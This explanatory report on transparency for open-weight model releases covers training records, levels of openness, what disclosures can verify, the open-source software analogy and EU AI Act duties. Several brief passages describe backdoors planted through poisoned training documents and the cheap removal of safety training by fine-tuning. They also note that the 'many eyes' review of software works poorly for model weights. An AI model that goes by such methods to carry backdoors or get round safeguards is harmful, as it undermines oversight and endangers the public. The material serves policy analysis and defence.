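# Transparency obligations for fine-tuning and safety measures in open-weight model releases: what disclosure can and cannot guarantee

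## What open-weight models are and how they are trained

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights, also called trained parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Most of the models in this debate are large language models, which write text. Their developers include Chinese start-ups, American technology companies and Swiss universities. Some developers also publish the training data and code, while many add only a description. Lawmakers, researchers and companies disagree about what developers should have to disclose about training data, later training and safety measures, and about what people who modify a model should disclose.

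Open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI openness*. The best of them are months behind the best proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

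### What weights are and why they are opaque

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns the tokens of a text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. Training starts with nearly random weights. A program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

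The finished weights are therefore the starting values plus an enormous number of small shifts, and the total does not reveal the individual shifts that produced it. No single weight corresponds to a particular document or holds a readable instruction. Training a model to refuse questions about explosives, or to favour one company's products, changes a great many weights at once. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that there is no clear semantic link between a model's weights and its behaviour. Researchers have extracted passages of training text by querying models, but tests for whether a given document was in the training set generally work poorly on foundation models. Someone who has only the weights can recover fragments of the training data but cannot compile a complete list of what it contained.

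Asking the model about its origin is no more reliable. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of Swiss models that sometimes name another company as their maker, particularly in less common languages. This happened even though the team had trained them on roughly 250,000 examples that mention the Apertus name and found no other provider's identity when it checked the fine-tuning data. The team's best guess is that the confusion came from text written by other models, either on the web or in borrowed training examples. Reliable information about a model's origin has to come from records kept during its development.

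### From pretraining to release

Apertus 1.5 is a good example to follow because its makers (ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre) published records for nearly every step. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the larger takes up about 132 gigabytes.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The first Apertus models, released in September 2025, were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Version 1.5 continued training from those weights on about 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, now including images and sound. Pretraining leaves behind a list of datasets with their versions and licences, the proportions in which the developer mixed them, the filtering code, the training settings, logs, and checkpoints (copies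 of the weights saved during training).

Such records are reliable only if developers keep careful track of their data. Xu and colleagues discarded their first run of the small model partly because its data mixture lacked the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The corpus was stored in personal directories with no single manifest, so the launch scripts included only part of it, and no one was alerted to the omission. A data list written in good faith from the plan would have been wrong for that run.

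Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations how an assistant should answer. For Apertus 1.5, the text portion of the data for this stage contained about 3.7 million examples, and the largest groups were mathematics and multilingual conversation. Other models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, generated many of the answers, so a full record of this stage would include those models as well as the datasets. Only about 16,000 of the examples, less than half of one per cent, taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The source dataset for these contained needless refusals and some harmful answers, so the team used one model to rewrite the responses and another to check them.

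The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones, for example by checking a mathematical result or running code against tests. Apertus used about 349,000 prompts for this stage. In the preference stage that followed, the small model wrote twelve answers to each prompt, a second model scored them for helpfulness, and training raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. The records from these two stages are prompts, checking programs, scoring instructions and settings. They contain few model answers because the model writes most of those during training.

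Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as its developer intends. The Apertus team did some of this in each round of fine-tuning on examples or preferences, then added a short final stage, using 8,354 prompts, on its charter, a public statement of the principles the models should follow. A judge model compared each response with the charter and wrote feedback. Training then moved the model towards the response it would have been more likely to give if it had seen that feedback. Only the small model went through this stage, because in trials it had damaged the large model's mathematical ability. The team later traced the fault to a mismatched configuration. The two models therefore have different safety training despite sharing a family name and version number, so a disclosure about "Apertus 1.5" in general would be wrong about one of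 them.

The team also released a checkpoint from the end of each main stage, so users can see which stage changed the model's behavior, which they could only guess from the finished model. On a set of difficult prompts, most of which look harmful but are benign, the small model refused 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after the later stages. Most of the increase came during preference training. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the figures show a trend more than an error rate.

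Before release, the team ran standard safety benchmarks and a manual review that could have blocked publication. The review covered chemical and biological weapons, among other subjects. The team published the benchmark scores but withheld the review's detailed criteria, saying they could help malicious users. It offers the review report on request. With the weights, it posted a summary of the training content, using the European Commission's template, and a document on transparency and copyright. It does not claim that either satisfies a legal obligation.

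*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls this whole trail of data, code and checkpoints the "model flow". The models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Their release distinguishes the pool of about 9 trillion cleaned tokens from the mix of about 6 trillion assembled from it for pretraining, a difference that a data list can easily blur. Training took roughly 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining and its extensions took 47 of those days, and all the later training took nine. This imbalance largely explains why most people who want their own model start from someone else's weights.

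### Levels of openness

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users access the model through an app or a paid interface. Developers can publish or withhold the weights, data and code separately. The table follows the classification Zingg and colleagues drew up in October 2026.

| Level | Weights | Training data | Training code | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
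| Closed | Private | Private | Private | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini |
| Open weights only | Public | Private | Private | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4 |
| Open weights and code | Public | Private | Public | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open weights and data | Public | Public | Private | Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Fully open | Public | All or most public | Public | Olmo, Apertus 1.5, Pythia, SmolLM3 |

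Every row but the first describes an open-weight model, since the term covers any model with downloadable weights, whatever else the developer withholds. Developers release some of the largest models as weights alone. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, after three more weeks of training that raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Fully open models tend to be smaller. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 16 billion parameters, for which the developers released checkpoints, settings and data mixtures from every major stage of training.

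Some models are hard to classify. NVIDIA withholds some of the data used to train its Nemotron 3 models because it lacks redistribution rights. Zingg and colleagues still count them as fully transparent, while Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses Nemotron as the prime example of a model in between. The definition used here requires the release of all or most of the data, so Nemotron 3 qualifies as fully open. A derivative model can also inherit gaps in disclosure from its base model. Locai Labs, a British company, published all the data it used to train its Jupiter model, but Jupiter builds on a Nemotron model, so part of the pretraining data remains unavailable.

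"Open source" is the least consistently used label. Lambert reserves it for models released with their data and code, but companies often apply it to models released as weights alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition from the Open Source Initiative, which also defines open-source software, and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

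### What happens after release

People share most open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models there into family trees, which link each base model to its derivatives, the models people make from it. One base model from IBM had 146 derivatives.

People make derivatives by fine-tuning a model on their own data, sometimes saving only a small add-on file of changes called an adapter. They also merge models by combining the weights of two or more. The simplest merge is a weighted average: if *A* and *B* are the parents' weights, the merged model's weights are *αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*, with *α* between 0 and 1. Merging takes little expertise and sometimes no specialised hardware. *Model Merging* (2026) puts merged models at roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard. Averaging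 weights uses no new training data, so the merged model's history consists of its parents' histories and the recipe for combining them.

People also compress models, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Compression can change how a model behaves, so test results for the original may not hold for a compressed copy. When the company OnPrem.ai tested Apertus 1.5 before its release, 8-bit versions performed almost exactly like the original, but the small model produced invalid numbers instead of predictions when one part of it used a 4-bit format.

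Others only repackage and redistribute models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) find a new layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models and the people who use them. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that republishes other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. Many users therefore get a model from someone who did not train it, and they may never see a disclosure on the original developer's page.

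A developer that finds a fault after release has no good way to fix it in every copy. It can take down its own download page, but copies remain on other people's machines, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that licence terms against misuse are often hard to enforce. It can publish a corrected version, but no established channel pushes updates to models that run offline, and a correction may not be compatible with a model that its user has altered. The Apertus team requires users to accept its terms before downloading, which gives it a way to notify them of updates, but not to reach anyone who obtained a copy elsewhere. Zingg and colleagues point out that people who download security updates for a web browser protect themselves, whereas someone who wants a model's help in building a weapon has an incentive to keep the faulty version. Such a person can also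 remove the safety training or run the model without safeguards that sit outside the weights, such as output filters.

### Who disclosures are for

A disclosure is a developer's statement about a model, and it can have three audiences. One is the public, including journalists, independent researchers and people whose writing or photographs may be in the training data. They want to know what went into a model, what values its developer trained it to follow, and whether the claims made about it are true.

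Downstream developers, who build products or derivatives on the model, want to know which base model they are really using, what its licence allows, how it was tested and where it fails. Small details matter to them. For example, OnPrem.ai found that a faulty settings file made a pre-release version of the large Apertus model invent the results of the software tools it called. The Apertus charter is also useful to these developers, because a company that dislikes one of its principles can see what to change and retrain the model.

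Regulators want evidence that a developer obeyed the law and took care to remove hazardous material from the training data. After an incident, they want to know who was responsible for which component. Developers can also give regulators, in confidence, information that would be dangerous or commercially costly to publish, so a duty to inform regulators need not require publication.

People disagree about how much disclosure these audiences are owed. Some argue that publishing all the training data is impractical because the corpora are enormous and full of material that developers have no right to republish. A provenance record identifies the model, who released it, what it derives from and what was done to it. This seems easier to produce, and its supporters argue that it would give downstream developers and regulators much of what they need. It is unclear what either kind of disclosure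 would guarantee. A provenance record can be false, and Zingg and colleagues argue that even when a developer publishes weights, data and code together, outsiders currently have no practical way to confirm that the data and code produced the weights.

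## What a disclosure can be asked to guarantee

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, puts a chat model online for anyone to download. In the release note it names the base model, Alder-8B, gives a hash of the weights file, describes 50,000 safety-training examples and reports that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. A customer who relies on the note may be relying on any of five claims:

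- Identity: this is the file that Larkfield released.
- Lineage: the model derives from Alder-8B, as stated.
- Process: Larkfield trained it as stated.
- Behaviour: it behaves as stated.
- Durability: it will still behave that way after someone modifies it.

None of these claims implies the next. A file can be genuine even if its stated origin is false. Two companies can start from Alder-8B and train it to behave in opposite ways. Careful training can fail, and a model that refuses almost every harmful request may refuse none after someone fine-tunes it. The later claims don't imply the earlier ones either, since the 98% figure could be accurate even if Larkfield had lied about the base model.

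### Statements, evidence and guarantees

Everything in the note is a statement, and statements are easy to make whether or not they are true. Evidence is something that would probably look different if the statement were false. A "guarantee" can mean either that the evidence leaves no realistic way for the statement to be false, or that somebody has promised to take responsibility if it is.

The IEC, which sets international standards for electrical technology, defines an attestation, such as a formal certificate, as a statement, issued after a review, that a product has been shown to meet specified requirements. It adds that this assurance "does not, of itself, afford contractual or other legal guarantees". Larkfield's note provides even less assurance, because nobody outside Larkfield has reviewed anything.

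Evidence for the same claim can be more or less rigorous and independent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades evidence on this basis, an idea it takes from the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four such levels for audits of the most advanced AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on a system and take the company's word for most things, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the next, they gather direct evidence over months, for $1 million or more, and could still miss an undisclosed training run. The third level looks very difficult today and the fourth infeasible, and the paper cautions that even at the fourth "no verification regime provides absolute guarantees". A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model is unlikely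 to buy even the cheapest of these audits, so its customers will probably have only the note, the file and whatever they can test for themselves.

### Reading the release note

Identity is the easiest claim to check. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file that produces the same one. The customer hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the hash in the note. A match shows that the file is the one the note's author hashed, and a mismatch refutes the claim. The customer still has to trust that Larkfield wrote the note. Zingg and colleagues describe an attacker who posts a tampered model on a website that imitates the original developer's. A customer who took the hash from the same fake page would still get a match, so the hash has to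 come from a source the attacker does not control, or carry a digital signature.

The hash does not help verify the model's lineage. By naming Alder-8B, Larkfield tells the customer which licence applies and which known faults to look for, but the customer has to trust that Larkfield used no other model. Someone who has the weights of both models can partly test this, because fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to its parent's.

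A case from June 2026 shows how a disclosure about a model's origin can be wrong. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model called Rio 3.5 Open and described it as post-trained from Qwen, a Chinese model. Nex-AGI, a laboratory in Shanghai, objected on 14 June. In a post by the user 00INDEX (2026), the laboratory reported that the weights were a weighted average of its own model (about 60%) and Qwen (about 40%). Gonçalves (2026) reports in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* that the city admitted an error. Checking the file's hash would not have revealed the error, because a matching hash confirms that a file is the one published but not how it was made.

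Prefeitura do Rio, the city government, acknowledges the merge on its revised page, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*. It says that it had uploaded the wrong file and that the intended model had also been distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), on the blog AkitaOnRails, allows that this may be true but notes that outsiders can analyse only what the city published. The city had replaced a refuted claim about the model's lineage with a claim about its training process, which is much harder to test.

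Larkfield's claim to have used 50,000 safety-training examples is of that kind. If Larkfield is honest, the customer may infer that it made some effort at safety training. The customer still has to trust that the examples exist, that they are any good and that the training run used them. That last condition can fail by accident, as it did when the Apertus team's launch scripts left out part of its data without anyone noticing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about any list of training data: whether the developer used everything on the list, and whether the list includes everything the developer used. It describes the second as very hard to answer for anyone who does not already know what to look for. Larkfield could publish 50,000 examples and train on every one, yet leave off the list another 5,000 that taught the model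 to favour a sponsor's products.

The training logs or a published dataset with only 30,000 examples could refute the claim. Querying the finished model is much less likely to refute it. A model that refused nothing would look suspicious, but later training might have erased the effect of real examples. Shen and colleagues expect that checks on how a developer obtained its data may have to start with complaints from data workers or vendors who know a statement is wrong.

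An accurate account of a model's training does not establish how the model behaves. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can correct for flawed data during training or introduce bias despite good data. The number of training examples is also a poor guide to behavior. The small Apertus model learned from roughly 16,000 refusal examples, but most of the large increase in its readiness to refuse borderline prompts came later, during preference training.

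The 98% refusal rate is a claim about behaviour, and it is less precise than it looks. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). Another model, the judge, labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the twenty runs. The results also varied with the judge. One judge counted 83.1% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B as refusals, and another counted 79.3%. That gap of 3.8 percentage points is larger than the 2% failure rate that Larkfield reports.

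An average refusal rate also doesn't show the effect of repeated attempts. If a model refuses a certain prompt nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one non-refusal in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anyone running the model on their own machine can try as many times as they like.

So the customer may infer that the model refused most of some set of prompts under some conditions. The customer has to trust Larkfield about which prompts it used, at what temperature, with what judge, and whether a filter was running outside the weights. If Larkfield publishes those details, anyone can repeat the test on the same weights, and a much lower score would refute the claim. A lower score on different prompts would not refute it, though it might matter more to the customer. Even then, outsiders would need the training data to check whether the test prompts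 were among the 50,000 training examples, in which case the model may have learned to refuse those particular prompts.

Larkfield's 98% figure describes the weights as released. Larkfield makes no claim about durability, though a hurried reader could easily assume one. The figure gives the customer no reason to expect the same result from a compressed copy, a merged model or a version that a stranger has fine-tuned. Zingg and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. If Larkfield did promise durability, one such experiment on its model would refute the promise. Confirming it would be much harder, because the promise covers every modification anyone might think of. Larkfield could honestly report only which modifications it tried, how much computing it used on them and how the model scored afterwards.

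### The argument from open-source software

Many people think openness can do better than this, citing the record of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Meta has relied heavily on this comparison to defend its open models, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma observed in Lawfare in 2024. The argument has four premises.

1. The developer publishes everything from which it built the product.
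2. Outsiders can confirm that the product they run came from those materials.
3. Outsiders can read the materials well enough to see what the product will do, and enough of them will look.
4. When someone finds a fault, the developer can repair it, and the people in danger can protect themselves by installing the repair.

If all of these premises hold, users don't need to rely much on the developer's honesty, and a developer with something to hide should expect to get caught. Programmers know the third premise as the "many eyes" principle.

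The premises are idealised even for software. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that some flaws in open code went unnoticed for years, and they cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. They compare what users of software and of models can do rather than what they are likely to do, which is generous to both sides.

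Most open-weight developers do not meet the first premise because they withhold their data, their code or both. Zingg and colleagues ask whether the argument works even for fully open models, which they call fully transparent. They find four differences from software that together undermine the other three premises.

#### Limited reproducibility

Users of open-source software can often check a program by rebuilding it from its published code under controlled conditions and comparing the result with the official version, bit by bit. The equivalent check for a model would be to train it again, which few organisations could afford for a large model. Even if the developer had been honest, the retrained model would probably not match the original, because the processors that train a model add up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. Each order produces slightly different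 rounding errors, and the differences grow as training goes on. A mismatch is therefore not evidence of dishonesty, and publishing weights, data and code does not show that the weights came from that data and code. Users can retrain parts of a model as an approximate check, and researchers have designed stronger proofs of how a model was trained, but none is yet practical for the largest models.

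#### Low interpretability

Nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read well-written code, and the training data is too large to inspect closely enough to find faults. A reviewer has to decide in advance what kind of fault to look for and build a detector for it. This makes it easier for a developer to hide something. A handful of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Zingg and colleagues point out that the same opacity also hinders attackers, who cannot be sure in advance what effect their poisoned data will have.

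#### Difficult patching

Most security fixes for software change a few lines of code. The quick fixes for a model are more fine-tuning or "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. Both are unreliable and sometimes only make the fault harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is the only sure way to remove a known fault, but few developers will pay for that each time someone finds one. Even a model retrained on harmless data can produce something harmful, because it can generate text that was not in that data.

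#### Harm to people who do not run the model

Each user who installs a software fix leaves attackers with fewer targets, but a corrected model does not protect people from someone who keeps the faulty version to help build a weapon. The victims may never have heard of the model, and they are no safer however many users install the correction. Zingg and colleagues conclude that a developer has to test a model before release on the assumption that adversaries will tamper with it.

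These differences affect disclosure in two ways. Because of poor reproducibility and interpretability, a reader learns less from published materials than a programmer learns from source code. The other two differences limit what anyone can do with what they learn. Larkfield's customers might prove that the model gives out dangerous instructions and publish the finding, but they would still have no way to withdraw the copies already in circulation.

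### Whom the user has to trust

The comparison by Zingg and colleagues summarized here concerns a dishonest developer. They do not conclude that fully open models are no better than closed ones.

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user takes on trust | The service runs the advertised model; training was safe and planted nothing malicious; updates will not change the behaviour | The published data and code produced the weights; the data hides no backdoor; any closed models that helped to make the data were sound | Little in principle; in practice, that the code is complete and that the other software it relies on, the build tools and the reviews are sound |
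| What the user can check | The model's answers | Hashes and signatures, code, data, weights and answers, plus parts of the training by repeating them | Hashes and signatures, source code, test results, and whether a rebuilt program matches |
| What a dishonest developer has to do | Keep the model's answers plausible and pass any required tests | The same, and also hide the deception in published data, code or weights | Make malicious code look harmless to reviewers, or hide it in the build tools |

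Guarantees about closed models are weak in practice as well as in theory. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it was serving. Someone who downloads weights does not have this problem, because they can run the same file they tested.

Larkfield's model belongs somewhere between the first two columns. Its customers can test the weights as thoroughly as they like, and no update will change their copy without their knowledge. But they have little more information about how Larkfield made the model than customers of a closed service have. Each item a developer publishes supports different claims, so a single scale from closed to open is a poor guide to how far to trust a model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) come to a similar view from the legal side, and now call for moving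 beyond the software analogy and choosing more precisely which components to open.

### What the analogy still supports

Defenders of openness have good replies to some of this. A training pipeline is largely code, which people can review like any other code. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face with malicious loading scripts that run on the user's computer. A reviewer can read exactly the script that will run, so the software argument applies in full here. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends that sites distributing models adopt the security principles that software repositories already follow.

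The reply is weaker for code that only the developer ran. Reviewers might spot a data-loading program that manipulates the order of training examples, a known way to poison a model, but they cannot confirm that the developer used it. Publishing the code that filters training data can also help attackers write poisoned documents that get past the filter.

Disclosure also helps people work out who is responsible when something goes wrong and respond faster, even if not every detail can be proved. If researchers find a serious fault in Alder-8B, Larkfield's customers know at once that they may have it too and which company to ask. If the fault lies in a published dataset, other developers can check whether they used it. A false record would undermine this benefit. For example, anyone who believed the first description of Rio 3.5 Open would have had no reason to act on a warning about Nex-AGI's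 model. Responsibility can be hard to establish even when the record is accurate, because a developer whose data contains a backdoor can plausibly answer that someone else planted it on a web page before the developer collected the page.

The most broadly applicable reply is deterrence. When a developer makes a public statement, critics have a specific claim to contest, and courts and customers can punish the developer if it is false. On this view, nobody needs to check every release, because a small risk of exposure keeps most developers honest. Zingg and colleagues doubt this. They argue that someone who publishes a program that does not match its source code runs a real risk because anyone can rebuild the program from the source and compare the two. Without such a check, the developer would have much less to fear, and perhaps nothing. They worry that unwarranted faith in deterrence would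 give users a false sense of security.

Large penalties on paper may do little to deter false disclosures without some means of detecting them. Suppose a developer gains *G* from a lie, loses *L* if exposed, and is exposed with probability *p*. A developer who cares only about money has reason to lie whenever *pL* is less than *G*. If outsiders would catch one lie in a hundred, *L* must be more than a hundred times *G* to deter it. Few developers are that calculating, though, and some would lose far more in reputation than in fines.

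A good test deters false claims only if someone uses it. Any competent laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, yet when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes act when regulators don't. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink that Coca-Cola promoted as containing pomegranate. Rio's merge came to light in a similar way, because Nex-AGI recognised its own work and had a motive to complain. Shen and colleagues add that a developer that fully describes its training data may invite copyright or privacy claims that cost more than the penalty for staying silent.

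Deterrence is therefore likely to be strongest where a claim is easy to check and somebody has a reason to check it. Larkfield would be foolish to post a false hash, and it would take a considerable risk by disguising a model's origin when the real parent is public and the parent's makers are watching. It could exaggerate the refusal rate more safely if it kept the test prompts private. If it invented the 50,000 training examples, it would have little to fear unless an employee spoke up or a regulator asked for the logs.

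## What the law requires developers of open-weight models to disclose

Larkfield wrote its release note voluntarily. A legislature can require developers to disclose certain information and let an authority see the records behind it. The European Union has gone furthest in both respects. The chapter of its AI Act on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers many open-weight releases. The United States and China have narrower rules, some of which don't apply to open-weight developers at all.

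### Who has to comply in the EU

The duties in the EU's AI Act fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model as a free download counts as placing it on the market, and a company based outside the EU can be a provider. The Act defines "general-purpose" loosely, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test. A model normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large corpus. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on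 them.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Suppose the developer of Alder-8B, the base model in the Larkfield example, trained its 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7 × 10²³ operations, so the developer is a provider.

Larkfield does not count as a provider under the Act. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and fine-tuning on 50,000 examples uses far less. The Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to spare most people who build on existing models. As a result, this chapter of the Act does not apply to the great majority of derivatives, and Larkfield's note is voluntary even in the EU.

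### The four duties of Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current wording, as consolidated on 27 July 2026 after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus left the four duties in Article 53 unchanged. It postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

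Under point (a), a provider must write and keep up to date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The documentation is private, but the provider must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if the Office requests it for itself or for a national authority.

Under point (b), the provider must give developers who intend to build the model into their AI systems enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their obligations under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

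Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. European rights holders can reserve their works from text and data mining, and the provider has to identify and respect those reservations. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the policy.

Only point (d) requires public disclosure. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following the Commission's template.

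Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. All providers must also cooperate with the authorities, who must keep the information they receive confidential.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts developers from duties (a) and (b) for models under a free and open-source licence, and Article 54 likewise exempts them from appointing a representative. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage.

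Many open-weight models fail the licence condition. The European Commission interprets it as excluding licences that limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required a separate licence above 700 million monthly users. A licence can still restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate.

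The developer can't charge for the model either. The Commission counts it as charging if companies must pay while academics do not, if the model works only with a paid support contract, or if the developer offers the model only on its own site and shows advertisements there. The developer may still sell optional services. It may also verify who its users are, but if it collects their personal data for anything beyond the model's security, the Commission treats that as payment.

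The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a product. A developer can meet these requirements without describing the model's training data, fine-tuning or safety tests.

Under these conditions, a developer that chooses a more permissive licence has less to document. A company that releases weights only for research has to document them for the authorities, but a company that releases the same weights to everyone does not.

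The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can contest the classification, but unless the Commission agrees, the duties apply from the moment the model passes the threshold. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category.

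Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the rule of thumb counts only that fraction, which lowers the total. A model with a trillion weights that uses 40 billion at a time would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it.

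### What recital 104 concedes

The recitals of an EU law explain the reasoning behind its articles. Recital 102 justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research, innovation and economic growth, and that developers who publish weights, architecture and usage information are already highly transparent.

The legislators qualified the second reason in the European Commission's *Recital 104*, where they accept that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" used to train or fine-tune the model, or on how the developer complied with copyright law. Exempt developers must therefore still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

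The weights also don't reveal the stages of training, the safety-training methods or the results of internal tests. The file required under point (a) would cover these, but the exemption removes that requirement. The Act therefore accepts an open release in place of a record of the training process, but not in place of information about data and copyright.

One argument for the exemption is that anyone can test open weights, so a written account of the training matters less than it would for a closed model. This is reasonable for claims about how a model behaves, but much weaker for claims about how it was trained. The exemption also spares small laboratories and universities considerable paperwork, and some of them publish far more than the file would contain anyway.

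### Where safety training comes in

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. *Annex XI*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists what the documentation for the authorities must contain. Section 1 applies to every provider that has to keep this documentation. It covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence, training methods and main design choices. The provider also has to describe where the data came from and how it was selected, the computing used, and the energy consumed.

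Section 2 applies only to systemic-risk models. The provider must describe in detail how it evaluated the model and include the results. Where applicable, it must also describe in detail its adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave) and its "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". "Alignment" here includes safety training, which Section 1 doesn't mention.

In practice, the two sections overlap somewhat. A provider describing its "training methodologies" under Section 1 could hardly leave out fine-tuning, and point (a) covers evaluation results for any model outside the exemption. But a short, general account would probably satisfy Section 1. Only systemic-risk providers have to give a detailed description, which only the authorities are entitled to see.

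Downstream developers get less information. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* covers the technical requirements for using the model and the type, origin and curation of its training data, but not the training process, safety training or test results. A company building a medical chatbot on a systemic-risk model therefore has no express right under the annex to learn what the model's developer trained it to refuse. The company could argue that it needs this information to understand the model's limitations, since point (b) protects that understanding.

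Neither annex mentions a base model. A voluntary code has the clearest request for developers to disclose whether they built their model from someone else's.

### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a code of practice. Those that decline have to prove compliance in another way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on documentation. Signatories promise to keep each version of their documentation for ten years after release, to protect it from unintended changes, and normally to answer a downstream developer's request for further information it needs within 14 days. Signatories check the quality of their own documents. The chapter does not apply to developers who qualify for the open-source exemption.

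The code includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks whether each field is for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream developers or some combination of them. For the main fields, downstream developers receive their information without having to ask, while the authorities have to request theirs.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
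| Base model or models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad types and sources of data, and how the provider processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
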